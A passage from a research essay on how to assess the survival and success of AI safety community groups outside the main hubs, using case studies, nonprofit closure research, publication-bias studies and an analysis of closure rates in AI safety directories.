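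Tracking groups by their people and grants is more reliable than tracking them by name, because a name search could turn up activity that belongs to another project. In October 2025 the centre quoted Reddel, then its director for advanced AI, in a press release about *the RAISE trilemma*. That RAISE was a European Commission plan for AI in science, unrelated to the Dutch course. Pivotal also shares its name with an unrelated contest, as a reader pointed out when the Swiss group announced the change.

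### Groups without paid staff

A group that loses its paid staff can look dormant when it isn't. EA Barcelona, a local effective altruism group, is a well-documented example from general community building rather than AI safety. It had grant-funded organizers from May 2023 to December 2025 and grew from a handful of participants to about 50 active members. In late October 2025, its funder declined to provide another year of support, without giving specific reasons. After other applications failed, the two organizers stopped looking for salaries and planned to hand the group to volunteers, expecting it to shrink.

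EA Barcelona will be smaller but still active if its volunteers keep meeting, though it may become dormant without any announcement if they stop. The group had been semi-dormant before, until paid work revived it in 2023, so an assessor should record dormancy with a date and change the code if the group revives. The loss also matters to AI safety in Spain because EA Barcelona had helped AI Safety Barcelona get started.

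An assessor who treated groups without paid staff as dormant would overlook most of Japan's active AI safety community. Koskinen estimates that Japanese AI safety groups, excluding the government's AI Safety Institute, employ the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people in total. Most of the groups he lists have a budget close to zero. Yet he counts about 80 AI safety events in Japan over the past year, and reports that Shiba AI Lab, which has about 35 unpaid researchers, has presented work at leading machine-learning conferences.

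### Faint traces in Asia

Searches in 2026 covering Japan, the Philippines and India found no closure notice from an AI safety group. The searches were only in English and did not cover China or Singapore, so the lack of documented cases is no reason to think that few groups closed. Some endings are mentioned only in passing, in documents about something else.

One example comes from AI Safety Tokyo's page on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money. Blaine Rogers, who started the group, mentions 14 seminars for business people that it ran with "the short-lived AI Industry Foundation". The foundation's event page, *Japan's AI Frontier*, confirms that it hosted seminars on AI regulation. No account of its ending turned up, and little besides Rogers's description suggests that it ended. The foundation is also a borderline case because it focused on helping businesses use AI,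 so an assessor would have to decide whether it was an AI safety group at all.

According to the same update, AI Safety Tokyo continued its seminars under other leaders after its founder, Rogers, moved back to Britain in late 2024. Many small groups would probably not survive the loss of their founder, but a founder's departure alone is not enough to conclude that a group has closed.

WhiteBox Research in Manila left a much fuller record but is still impossible to classify. Its founders began in August 2023, aiming to train people in the Philippines to study the inner workings of AI models. On Manifund, they reported that they had chosen 13 of 53 applicants and that 10 of the 13 had reached the research phase. Co-founder Brian Tan later wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund had approved $93,200 in September 2024, enough for a scaled-down second cohort. The team had rented an office until May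 2025. Tan's final reports on the Manifund grants describe progress on the second cohort, and his page has no later update about the group.

WhiteBox may have closed, or it may simply have stopped posting on a site where it was no longer raising money, so the right code is "unknown". Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance at AI Safety Diliman* (2026) shows another group working in the area in May 2026, on subjects such as AI in call centres. No source found describes this group as WhiteBox's successor.

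The people are easier to trace than the organization. According to the Luma event page *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, WhiteBox's former learning director Kyle Reynoso went on to a research fellowship at Pivotal. The page mentions Condor Global SEA, an AI safety camp for Southeast Asians held in Singapore, only as another speaker's former workplace. Such biographies show that a project existed and that someone left it, but not whether the project ended.

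A search for closures in India found only launch announcements. *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India*, for example, announced a course by Axiom Futures for the summer of 2024. The search did not establish whether Axiom Futures still runs courses, so its status should also count as unknown.

Even a complete list of organizations would miss some losses. Koskinen knows roughly a dozen people who came to Japan from abroad, did independent safety research for around six months, found no funding and left the field. He guesses the real number is two to four times higher. These people may not have founded an organization, so there might be none to record as closed.

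### Whether closure means failure

There is a good case for treating closure as a bad sign. Groups that please their funders and users usually find a way to continue, and RAISE shows how closure can follow from weak results. Its founder took funders' refusals as a judgment on the project and largely accepted that judgment. If most closures were like this one, an assessor with nothing better could reasonably use closure as a stand-in for failure.

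Other closures fit that account poorly. Arkose, a field-building group included here only for comparison, closed in 2025 after applying to all the major funders interested in its kind of work. *Arkose is Closing* reports that it had held calls with 311 professionals, 78 percent of whom said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. People may answer generously when an organization asks whether it helped them, so the figure could overstate Arkose's effect. It is still a reason to look at the group's work before calling the closure a failure.

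A closed project can also leave something useful behind. RAISE kept its course material online and invited others to reuse it. Its lecturer, Robert Miles, won a grant to continue making educational material about AI safety. The founder took a job as a software developer at a Dutch public-sector bank and hoped to start another venture in five to ten years. The leader of AI Safety Support later built Ashgro, which continues one of the old group's services by handling accounts and grants for AI safety projects.

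An assessor should be careful about how much credit to give a closed group for what continues after it. Material that stays online has value if people use it, but the RAISE post-mortem gives no figures on use. Miles might have done the same work if RAISE had never existed. In a note added in 2021, the founder contrasts RAISE with a promising new course from Cambridge, but does not claim that one led to the other. The Cambridge team used existing readings instead of writing its own, which the founder thought made the task far easier. If every departing employee and every later project counted in a closed group's favour, almost no group would be judged a failure. An assessor should credit a group for a successor only when there is a documented transfer of staff, material or money, and should apply the same rule to groups that stayed open.

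The note also shows how explanations for a closure can change. In 2019 the founder's lessons were mostly about starting with too little money and too few contacts. Two years later, the founder thought the decisive mistake had been writing a course from scratch. An assessor would have attributed RAISE's closure to a lack of resources in 2019, but might have attributed it to poor design in 2021.

Staying open doesn't prove that a group has succeeded, either. When Rogers asked for retrospective funding for AI Safety Tokyo's first year, he made separate, rough estimates of the chances of survival and success. He started from a popular but unsourced claim that 30 percent of nonprofits fail within ten years, and calculated that a new group had a 96 percent chance of surviving its first year. He put the chance of success at only about 50 percent, even though he defined success modestly, as getting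 people other than his immediate friends to come and keep coming.

Survival is the weakest evidence of good work when a group costs almost nothing to run. A group with salaries has to persuade a funder every year or two that its work is worth paying for, while a volunteer reading group can continue for as long as a few people enjoy it. If volunteer groups turned out to last longer than funded ones, the reason could simply be that nobody could stop them.

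Money doesn't guarantee results either. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body that opened in February 2024, received about $56 million in a recent supplementary budget. Koskinen says it has published testing guides and an open-source evaluation tool but no evaluations of the most advanced models, and that none of its main activities does much to change his view of how AI will turn out. He also credits it with making Japan a neutral party in international discussions. His own community has tried without success to get money from the institute, so he is not an impartial judge, and most of the budget arrived too recently to have produced much. But a list that recorded only whether organizations were open would rate the institute and Shiba AI Lab equally, and both above a closed group that had done better work than either.

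### Recording status and achievement separately

An invented cohort of 20 non-hub groups shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose an assessor has defined success in advance and found all 20 groups.

| What happened to the AI safety work | Groups | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Still running where it started | 8 | 3 |
| Moved to a hub | 3 | 2 |
| Passed to a new organization | 2 | 1 |
| Ended when the group pivoted | 2 | 0 |
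| Ended when the group closed | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 7 |

The true success rate is 35 percent. An assessor who counts every exit as a failure will find 3 successes and report 15 percent, while one who counts all continuing work as a success will find 13 and report 65 percent. One who looks only at the eight groups still running where they started will find 3 successes and report 38 percent. This last figure is close to the true rate only because leaving out the pivots and closures raises it about as much as leaving out the groups that moved or passed on their work lowers it.

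Using two separate columns avoids the first two errors, and keeping every group in the table avoids the third. For the real cases, the achievement column includes only what is documented in the sources. The column contains no grades, because grading the groups would require a common definition of success and a check of their claims about themselves.

| Group and place of founding | Status | Documented achievement |
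|---|---|---|
| RAISE, Netherlands | Closed in 2019 | Basic version of a course; material left online, with no figures on use |
| AI Safety Support, Australia | Own programme closed; charity continued to support other projects | Coaching, newsletter and fiscal sponsorship; leader went on to build Ashgro |
| GoodAI, Prague | Open; pivoted in about 2018–19 | Safety workshop and a competition on avoiding an AI race |
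| AI Roadmap Institute, Prague | Probably dormant | Same workshop as GoodAI, to be counted once |
| CHERI, now Pivotal Research, Switzerland | Open; fellowship in London since 2024 | Three fellowships before the move and several after it |
| Centre for Future Generations' advanced AI team, Brussels | Transferred to Arq in 2026 | Research cited in EU strategies and private briefings, by its own account |
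| AI Safety Tokyo, Japan | Open, run by volunteers | Regular seminars and two international conferences |
| AI Industry Foundation, Japan | Ended, date unknown; borderline as an AI safety group | 14 seminars run jointly with AI Safety Tokyo |
| WhiteBox Research, Manila | Unknown | 10 of 13 participants in the first cohort reached the research phase |

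## Why failed projects often leave no written account

A failed project leaves a written account only if someone has the time and a reason to write one, and if later readers can still find it. RAISE's founder wrote a long post-mortem, but no closure notice has turned up for WhiteBox Research or the AI Industry Foundation.

### From the last grant to the public record

A hypothetical group in Zagreb has a one-year grant that pays two people to teach students about AI safety. Few students apply, and the funder declines to pay for a second year. The two staff members and the funder then know a good deal about what went wrong. Five years later, an assessor may find only a line in the funder's list of grants.

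The founders of a failed project may not know why funders rejected it. The American field-building group Arkose reported "little to no feedback" from the funders it had approached. When a reader asked why the project had not appealed to funders, Arkose could only guess that they feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety. Another reader thought funders had good reasons for not explaining every rejection, but regretted that outsiders learned so little. Reviews of a funder's past grants can also stay private, as with an unpublished grantee-by-grantee review of Long-Term Future Fund grants. The founders in Zagreb might be willing to explain their closure and still not know the main reason for it.

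When the salaries stop, the two staff members need new jobs, and nobody is paying them to write an account of the project. If they hope to stay in AI safety, they also have to consider that their next employer or funder may read whatever they publish. A careful funder might think better of them for a frank account, but they would be taking the risk mainly to help strangers who might start a similar group.

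Official registers don't reliably record that an organization has closed. Hernandez Ortiz (2022), in *Organizational Discontinuity in Nonprofit Organizations*, investigated 398 American charities that were operating in 2003 and that a research team later suspected had disappeared. Using regulatory filings, old websites, social media and local news, she concluded that 167 had closed, and that 71 of those (43 percent) had never reported it to federal or state authorities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *For some charities shutting down helps protect their legacies*, also reported that many American charities close quietly, without giving up their tax-exempt status.

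She also found that 107 of the 398 suspected disappearances were still active, many of them under a new name or address, and she could not classify another 43. An assessor who relies on first impressions will therefore miss some closures and mistake some active organizations for closed ones. These were fairly substantial organizations, since the original sample left out charities with annual receipts below $25,000. A reading group in Zagreb that never registered would have no filing to check.

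Websites can become misleading once nobody maintains them. One of the closed charities had an unofficial site, unchanged since 2013, that was labelled "Retired website", and assessors can rarely expect a clearer notice. The former site of a charity that merged with another now serves an unrelated commercial purpose. If the Zagreb group stops paying for its web address, its course materials and participant numbers may disappear too.

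Any account that remains may be hard to find if it isn't in English. If a project's founders announce its end in Croatian on a student association's page, an assessor who searches in English will probably miss it. How often this happens to AI safety groups is unknown, and the English-only searches described earlier could not have shown it.

### What former leaders say when someone asks

"Tales from the Grave" (Hager, Galaskiewicz and colleagues, 1996) examines how closed nonprofits explain their own end. Searing (2020), in *Life, Death, and Zombies*, describes it as a narrative approach to nonprofit demise. The paper is part of a long-running study of charities in Minneapolis and St Paul. *How Nonprofits Close* (Duckles, Hager and Galaskiewicz, 2005) later analysed a set of interviews from that study in detail.

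The study had a good sampling frame, a federal list of charities current in October 1979. Researchers took a random sample from it and interviewed 229 charities in 1980 and 1981. They went back three times, the last in 1994. By then 74 organizations had left the study, but only 39 of them had closed. The others had moved away, merged, changed their legal form or stopped taking part. Hager looked for people from 37 of the closed organizations and got interviews about 31. He either could not find anyone from the other six or was turned down.

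Most of the closed organizations were very small, with little or no paid staff, which makes them a better comparison for local AI safety groups than mutual funds are. Their former leaders usually gave several reasons:

| What the account of closure included | Organizations (of 31) |
|---|---|
| Staff, volunteers or members losing commitment, leaving or quarrelling | 24 |
| Funders, clients or the public losing interest | 21 |
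| A financial crisis | 15 |
| A failed programme | 11 |
| A completed mission | 6 |

Six of the 31 had closed because they had achieved their goals, so counting every closure as a failure would have misjudged about a fifth of them. Money also mattered less than one might expect. The most elaborate sequence of events the researchers tested fitted ten organizations, and still fitted all ten after they removed financial crisis from it. Financial trouble tended to come alongside another problem, such as a failed programme or a gradual loss of volunteers.

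Duckles and colleagues had expected more conflict than they found. People described organizations that had dissolved or withered, and one said "we just stopped meeting". That may partly explain why written accounts are missing, because a group that fades away has no final day on which to publish an announcement.

Some people refused to talk because they did not want to reopen old wounds, and others gave few details, but most seemed pleased that someone had asked. Much of the information had survived in people's memories, and an interviewer with a list recovered it for 31 of the 37 organizations. The information was imperfect because some of the organizations had been closed for more than ten years, and many interviewees were the directors or board members who had taken the blame. When Hager found two people from the same organization, their accounts occasionally conflicted. The six missing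 organizations may also have had the most painful endings, in which case even this careful study underrepresented such endings.

### The file drawer as a measured comparison

Social scientists call the failure to report disappointing results the "file-drawer problem", after the drawer where a researcher leaves an experiment that didn't work. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) measured it in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* using the archive of TESS, a programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for places, reviewers assess each proposal, and the archive includes every study the programme has run. Franco and colleagues therefore had a full list of what was started, as Wald did, whereas assessors of AI safety groups have no such list.

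The researchers began with all 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. They searched for resulting papers and emailed the teams behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. They were able to analyse 221 studies. They classed a study's results as strong if the tests supported all or most of its hypotheses, null if all or most were unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

| Result | Share of the 221 studies | Share of these published |
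|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41% | About 60% |
| Mixed | 37% | About 50% |
| Null | 22% | About 20% |

Most of the unpublished results were lost before a journal editor saw them. Researchers never wrote up 65 percent of the null results, and strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up. Once a study was written up, the strength of its results made no significant difference to whether a journal published it.

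Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed emails from researchers who had found null results and had not written them up. Fifteen had given up because they thought a null result could not be published, even though some found theirs interesting. Nine had moved on to other work. Two had eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses using smaller, less representative samples, and readers of those papers would not have known that a better test had failed.

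In these figures a strong result was about three times as visible as a null one. If the same ratio held for successful and failed AI safety groups, a true success rate of 25 percent would look like 50 percent. But estimates of the ratio vary widely. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) estimates that significant results are ten to a hundred times as likely to enter the published record. At a ratio of ten, a true success rate of 25 percent would look like 77 percent. The researchers used language models to classify about 100,000 political science articles, and fewer than 2 percent of those that used statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. They had no record of every study attempted, so their estimate rests on assumptions about how often researchers obtain null results. It also reflects authors leaving null results out of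 the abstract or reanalysing the data until something significant appears.

Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, found little sign that missing results in economics were mainly nulls that researchers had hidden. They looked for a result on every hypothesis registered for 317 randomized trials between 2015 and 2017. After eight or nine years, 58 percent of the hypotheses still had no reported result. Of the results they did find, 64 percent were null, and the results they later obtained from the researchers were null about as often. Those later results came from only 27 studies, so the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. When researchers explained a gap, about half of the hypotheses concerned had gone untested because the trial had fallen through or nobody had collected the data.

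The borrowed ratios range from roughly one to a hundred, so an assessor can't use them to estimate how visible a failed group in Zagreb is, but the comparison does help show where to look for an explanation. Almost anyone can publish a post-mortem on LessWrong or a similar forum, so if accounts of failed AI safety projects are missing, the most likely reason is that nobody wrote them.

In other respects an experiment is a poor model for an organization. A null result can come from excellent work, and the researcher who found it still has a job, a computer and the data. The founder of a group that shut down may have lost all three, which would make a written account less likely than in TESS. But a forum post takes much less effort than a journal article. Most groups also leave some trace from when they were running, such as an event page or a course announcement, while an unpublished experiment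 leaves almost none.

Reporting habits can also change. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) repeated the TESS analysis on later projects, from a period when many social scientists were campaigning for more open research. Researchers still tended not to write up null results, but the tendency was substantially weaker.

### Two American closures and their non-hub counterparts

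Arkose and the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, both ran out of money in 2025 and left written accounts. In a short notice, Arkose blamed a lack of funding and offered to talk to anyone planning something similar. The 78 percent figure mentioned earlier covers only the 52 percent of people who gave feedback straight after their first call, so roughly 126 of the 311 are known to have said the call accelerated their involvement. Those who gave no feedback may have been just as pleased or may have been dissatisfied.

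CAIP left much more in writing. When the group had 30 days to find new money, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote an appeal arguing that its work was extremely important and going well. He planned it as the first of about six posts. CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* listed what the staff had finished in their "last normal week", including an estimate of what the group's model legislation would cost to implement. CAIP employed people whose job was to write and persuade, and they were still at work as it wound down. The Zagreb group would have no such staff, and nobody would still be at work as it closed.

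An appeal for money is awkward evidence because its author has every reason to stress achievements and treat funding as the only problem. The appeal alone also won't show whether the group survived. A CAIP staff member later said that funders had set a very high bar for advocacy, but that CAIP had also hired too quickly, its team had disagreed about direction, and two founding members had left early. An assessor who had read only CAIP's appeal would have recorded just a lack of funding. In the Minneapolis interviews, too, financial trouble was seldom the only problem.

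The known cases don't support the idea that groups in the hubs explain their closures while groups elsewhere don't. RAISE's founder was at least as frank as anyone at Arkose or CAIP, and the leader of AI Safety Support in Australia wrote openly about burnout. All these accounts were written in English by people used to writing for the same few websites. Nobody knows how many projects in Berkeley or London have closed without publishing an account.

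Failed projects may be less visible outside the hubs, but this is a hypothesis. It is plausible because a founder in Berkeley has more colleagues who will notice that a project has stopped and mention it to others. But founders in a hub may also have more to lose by being candid, since they are likely to meet the same funders and employers again. RAISE's founder took a job at a bank and could criticize the project without worrying much about future grants. To test the hypothesis, someone could take one funder's old list of grants, spend equal time searching for each recipient, and compare how often they can find out what happened to those inside and outside the hubs.

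### Private and public accounts of failure

The founders in Zagreb could publish what they know or tell only their funder. The case for telling only the funder is strongest when the reasons for closing are personal. In the Minneapolis study, one arts organization closed after its two directors divorced, and another group closed after an accident left its director unable to work. In a team of two, any honest public account of such an ending identifies the people involved, including those who would rather not discuss it. Founders may also be wrong about a former colleague, who must then either argue in public or accept an unfair record. If publication is compulsory, people can protect themselves by writing something bland.

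Even a confidential report may not be candid, because someone who hopes the same funder will support their next project has good reason to describe the last one too favourably. A private report also helps only its recipient. Franco and colleagues worry that researchers will waste effort repeating experiments that have already failed, and a founder in Bucharest could just as easily repeat the Zagreb course. Publication also lets former participants and colleagues correct the account.

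Much of the disagreement over what to disclose goes away once funders report a project's status separately from the reasons it ended. To correct for survivorship bias, an assessor needs to know that a project existed, when it ended and what it produced. A funder could publish those facts in two lines without assigning blame. The reasons are more sensitive, but new founders need them.

Anonymized reports are one way to share accounts of failed projects. Duckles and colleagues counted types of event across 31 unnamed organizations and illustrated them with brief examples. This would be harder in AI safety, where "a course in Croatia that closed after one year" might describe only one group. A funder would have to pool many closed projects, probably across several countries, and leave out details that might interest readers. Anonymous accounts also can't be matched to a list of grants, so an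 assessor could count the same closure twice.

Another option is to publish the account later. After two or three years, the people involved have usually found other work and may understand the failure better, as RAISE's founder did when adding a note in 2021. Because memories fade in the meantime, it would be sensible to write the account at once and delay only its publication, though people may then forget to release it.

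The funder and the group could agree on a report, whatever its form, before either knows how the project will turn out. Psychology journals have tried something similar with registered reports, which they accept based on the study's design before the results are known. Briggs and colleagues cite an early comparison in which 96 percent of standard psychology articles had significant results, compared with 44 percent of registered reports. Researchers who choose that format may differ from those who don't, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

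The funder could also do most of the writing. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues tested this in an experiment on the researchers behind the 317 registered economics trials. Some received an email encouraging them to report, with an empty form. This made no difference to how many results became available, though it produced a few explanations. Others received a form that Hoces de la Guardia's team had filled in as far as it could, so they only had to correct it and fill the gaps. That recovered about a tenth of the missing results and explained the absence of roughly another sixth. A third group was also offered 30 hours of a research assistant's time or $1,500, but this had no further effect, and none of them followed up on the money.

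A funder could copy the second approach by drafting a one-page summary from the original application and progress reports, then asking the former grantee to correct it. Money might matter more to a founder who has just lost a salary than to an economist who still has one. But about nine tenths of the missing results stayed missing even after this help, and most of those gaps went unexplained, although the researchers could identify and contact the authors. The experiment began eight or nine years after registration, so a funder that asked in the month a grant ended might do considerably better.

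## What AI safety directories and headcounts record about closures

An assessor who can't find a written account of a failed project will probably turn to a list of AI safety organizations. Several such lists are public, and people use them to work out how big the field is and who does what. Most compilers wanted to help readers find active groups, so they had little reason to look for closed ones.

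### McAleese's headcount

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) counted 70 organizations doing technical AI safety research, 67 of them active. He also counted 49 organizations working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. He estimated that the two groups together employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people.

McAleese found organizations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, and used some data from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He then estimated the organizations' headcounts from their websites. This is a sensible way to measure the field's current size but a poor way to find closed groups, because a group whose website has gone is hard to find and has no site from which to estimate its headcount.

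The year-of-closure column in the technical table has three entries, all dated 2024: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and the NYU Alignment Research Group in New York. The NYU group technically counts as a non-hub closure, since New York is outside the three hubs, but the table lists no closures in continental Europe or Asia.

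MIRI turned from technical research to advocacy rather than closing, and the non-technical table lists it as a new organization founded in 2024. Treating this change as an ending makes sense in a count of technical researchers, but an assessor who copied the column would record the end of an organization that still works on AI safety. GoodAI moved away from safety in about 2018 or 2019 but appears as an active technical safety organization with five staff.

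The non-technical table has no closure column, which matters more for non-hub groups than for others because most of the European and Asian organizations that McAleese found are in that table. At least eight of its 45 rows are organizations in continental Europe or China, including SaferAI and CeSIA in France, the Simon Institute in Geneva and Concordia AI in Beijing. The technical table has at least four groups in continental Europe or Asia.

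The table also omits the Center for AI Policy in Washington, which ran out of money only months before the count, so even recent, well-documented closures can be missing from a list.

Many active groups are missing too. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley wrote that many Chinese groups were "notably missing" from the technical table, including some that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups. McAleese replied that he had tried to find as many organizations as possible and asked for suggestions. Only one row, Yaodong Yang's research group at Peking University, clearly belongs to a Chinese institution. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, which suggests that more than one Chinese group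 is active.

### A closure rate of about 1 percent a year

The technical table gives enough dates to calculate closures per organization-year, where organization-years are the total number of years that all the groups operated. FHI contributes 19 organization-years, from 2005 to 2024, and a group founded in 2023 and still open in 2025 contributes two. This rate is fairer than the share of organizations that closed (three of 70, or about 4 percent), which treats a group founded in 2025 as if it had had as long to fail as one founded in 2005.

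The published table has 69 rows, probably because McAleese merged a duplicate entry for Apart Research without changing his total. These rows add up to 277 organization-years:

3 closures / 277 organization-years = 1.1 percent a year

Three closures would be too few for a precise estimate even if the table were complete. The usual 95 percent interval for a count this small gives an annual rate between about 0.2 and 3.2 percent. The table is also very unlikely to be complete, which is a larger problem.

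The 66 groups without a closure year account for 232 of the 277 organization-years. McAleese mostly found these groups because they existed in 2025. A group founded in 2016 had to survive nine years to be found this way, so those nine years could not have included a closure. Counting them as years in which the group might have closed makes closure look rarer than it was.

The dates of the closures point to the same problem. The table begins with MIRI's founding in 2000 and records no closure before 2024. It seems more likely that searches in 2025 found only recent or famous closures than that no technical AI safety organization closed in all that time. Counting only 2022 to 2025 leaves 149 organization-years and the same three closures, which nearly doubles the closure rate to 2 percent a year.

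Missing closures can change the rate a great deal because there are so few closures to begin with. Suppose the table omits some closed groups that each lasted three years:

| Closed groups missing from the table | Closures in total | Organization-years | Closure rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 277 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 8 | 292 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 13 | 307 | 4.2% |
| 20 | 23 | 337 | 6.8% |

If ten groups were missing, McAleese would have overlooked about one organization in eight, a good result for someone searching the web alone. The closure rate would still be almost four times the rate in his table.

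Surviving groups missing from the table make the closure rate look too high. If 30 Chinese groups had each operated for three years without closing, including them would add 90 organization-years and lower the original rate to 0.8 percent. But canceling out ten missing closures would take almost 900 extra organization-years. Unless the table omits hundreds of surviving groups, the true rate is probably higher than 1 percent.

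Of the 69 groups, 53 date from 2021 or later, which helps explain why only 4 percent are recorded as closed. Using organization-years corrects for short follow-up only if a group is equally likely to close in every year of its life. New groups often start with a grant that covers the first year or two, so their early years may be unusually safe. If so, a rate based mostly on young groups will understate the risk they face later. The effect looks small in this table, since leaving out the 30 groups founded since 2023 raises the rate only from 1.1 to 1.2 percent, so missing closures are the greater concern.

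The rate is more sensitive to how McAleese coded individual groups than its one decimal place suggests. If MIRI's change doesn't count, the rate falls to 0.7 percent. If GoodAI's move away from safety then counts as a 2018 exit, the rate returns to 1.1 percent. The two changes cancel out in the overall rate but not in a comparison by region, because MIRI is in Berkeley and GoodAI is in Prague.

### The closure rate in continental Europe and Asia

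The technical table doesn't give locations, so an assessor has to add them. The four groups that are easy to place in continental Europe or Asia are GoodAI and the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, Lakera in Zurich, and Yang's group in Beijing. Together they have 20 organization-years and no recorded closure, which could look like evidence that groups in these regions tend to last.

The absence of recorded closures is very weak evidence that these groups rarely close. If such groups had a 5 percent chance of closing each year, an assessor who followed them for 20 organization-years would still see no closures about 36 percent of the time. The result also depends on how the assessor treats one group, GoodAI. Counting its exit gives the four groups one exit in 13 organization-years and raises the exit rate from zero to about 8 percent a year, but neither rate is a reasonable estimate.

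Leaving out closed organizations also affects estimates of the field's growth. McAleese found that the number of active technical organizations grew by about 24 percent a year. He calculated the totals for past years from the founding and closure dates in his table. A group that opened in 2017 and closed in 2020 should raise the totals for those years but not the total for 2025. Omitting it makes the field's past size look smaller and its growth look faster. The field has clearly grown a lot, but some of the measured growth may come from closed groups missing from the table.

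### A history built from events

The genealogy of AI safety, published in July 2026, lists 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026, involving 129 organizations, people and other actors. The events include foundings, grants, publications and closures. Each has a source and a confidence rating, so readers can check the evidence for a closure.

Only three of the 14 closures or pivots in the dataset are closures. One is the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. The other two are FHI and OpenAI's Superalignment team, which both ended in 2024. All three were prominent, and the Superalignment team was part of a company. The other 11 events are pivots, a category that includes more than moves away from AI safety. Three of them are MIRI's, including its change of direction in 2024.

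McAleese's table and the genealogy each record three closures, but only FHI is counted as a closure in both. McAleese also counts MIRI, which the genealogy treats as a pivot, and the NYU group. The genealogy also counts a team inside OpenAI and a funder, which McAleese had no reason to include in a table of technical research organizations. An assessor who relied on either source alone would miss two of the three closures in the other.

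The genealogy warns that its event counts measure how much was collected rather than how much happened. Recent years are denser partly because the author searched them in more detail. This warning applies particularly to the comparison of 31 organizations founded since 2024 with eight closures or pivots in the same period. The author found new organizations through an analysis of the field's growth on the EA Forum, where McAleese had published his tables. A small group could therefore be included in the founding total because a table listed its founding date, but there was no similar table of recent closures. The finding that 2024 was a record year for new organizations also rests partly on McAleese's tables, so it doesn't independently confirm his growth estimate.

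The same author distinguishes between having recent events in the dataset and being active, since several lines of research have no recent events but still produce papers. For example, reward modelling, which trains AI systems on judgments of their output, has no event after 2017, although papers on it continued to appear under a newer name. A group outside the main hubs can likewise drop out of an event record without having closed.

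### The AISafety.com map and its graveyard

Of these lists, the AISafety.com map makes the most deliberate effort to keep a record of closed projects. It began in 2023 as a map that drew its entries from a spreadsheet and was open to corrections (*aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*). The second version, announced in *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025), sorts organizations, programmes and resources into 16 categories. It also includes a "graveyard" of discontinued projects, which its makers added because they thought it useful for people to see them.

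Keeping those entries is better than deleting them because it gives an assessor names to follow up and shows that someone once thought each project worth listing. Searches in 2026 found no breakdown of the graveyard by country, though one would be useful and easy to compile. Even a complete breakdown would cover only projects that somebody had noticed. For example, a study group in Jakarta that met for six months and never told the map's editors would be in neither the active list nor the graveyard.

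The map's editors depend on people to tell them about changes. Robertson says in *Bryce Robertson's quick takes* that the site's maintainers used to update its resources largely as they heard of changes, and later added scheduled sweeps of each database. The sweeps should help catch closures, because the founders of a closed group gain almost nothing by asking for its removal, while the founders of a new group are likely to ask for a listing so that participants and funders can find it.

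On 7 March 2026, the list of entries on the map still included several organizations whose status was doubtful:

- AI Safety Support appeared as a resource, with a note that it now served chiefly as the home of a collection of links. Its own coaching programme had closed. The note is accurate, but an assessor who counted names would record a surviving organization.
- The NYU Alignment Research Group appeared as a group doing experimental work on language models, although McAleese had recorded its closure in 2024. At least one of the two lists must be wrong or out of date, unless they mean different things by the group.
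- WhiteBox Research appeared as a Filipino nonprofit training researchers in Southeast Asia. The description gives no date for its latest activity, so it does not settle whether WhiteBox is still operating.
- Ought appeared as a research lab. It had sold its intellectual property and moved most of its staff to a new company, Elicit, in September 2023.

An editor might reasonably hesitate to move a project like Ought to the graveyard, because it still exists and spends money on its mission, though it no longer does the research the map lists it for. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes the spin-off of Elicit, and a commenter there adds that Ought still has an independent board and about $8 million from selling its Elicit shares. It recently gave roughly $1 million to another nonprofit.

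The map also lists some inactive blogs outside its graveyard. For example, it describes Paul Christiano's blog as no longer active but having a good archive. An assessor should therefore read each entry's description before counting it as a survivor.

Local groups have a separate page on the same site. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities* gives each community an activity level, such as "active" or "very active". These levels can show a slow decline that an open-or-closed label would miss. To measure how long groups last, however, an assessor would need to know when the editors last checked each level and what it was before.

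### AI Watch and lists with entry rules

AI Watch is a database of people and organizations in AI safety and the positions people hold. GoodAI asked to be added in 2017, when it was still working on safety. Such requests are an ordinary way to improve a database, but they favour groups that know it exists and have someone with time to write in. A reading group in Manila might not have heard of the database or have anyone free to contact it.

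Records of people's positions could help find unannounced closures. If everyone who worked for a group has left for another job and nobody has replaced them, the group has probably stopped, even if its website still looks active. This works less well for groups run by volunteers, who may never list their roles anywhere.

Some directories exclude closed projects by rule. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists only programmes that are "currently operating" and have a recent or upcoming cohort. This is the right rule for applicants, but it means the directory can't show how often training programmes survive.

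Other lists leave out closed groups unintentionally. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) includes a roundup of organizations that campaign for AI safety. The organizations wrote most of the summaries themselves, and Gates says that nobody independently verified their claims. As with annual reviews, a group that had already closed probably had no one to write a summary.

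### Projects that barely started

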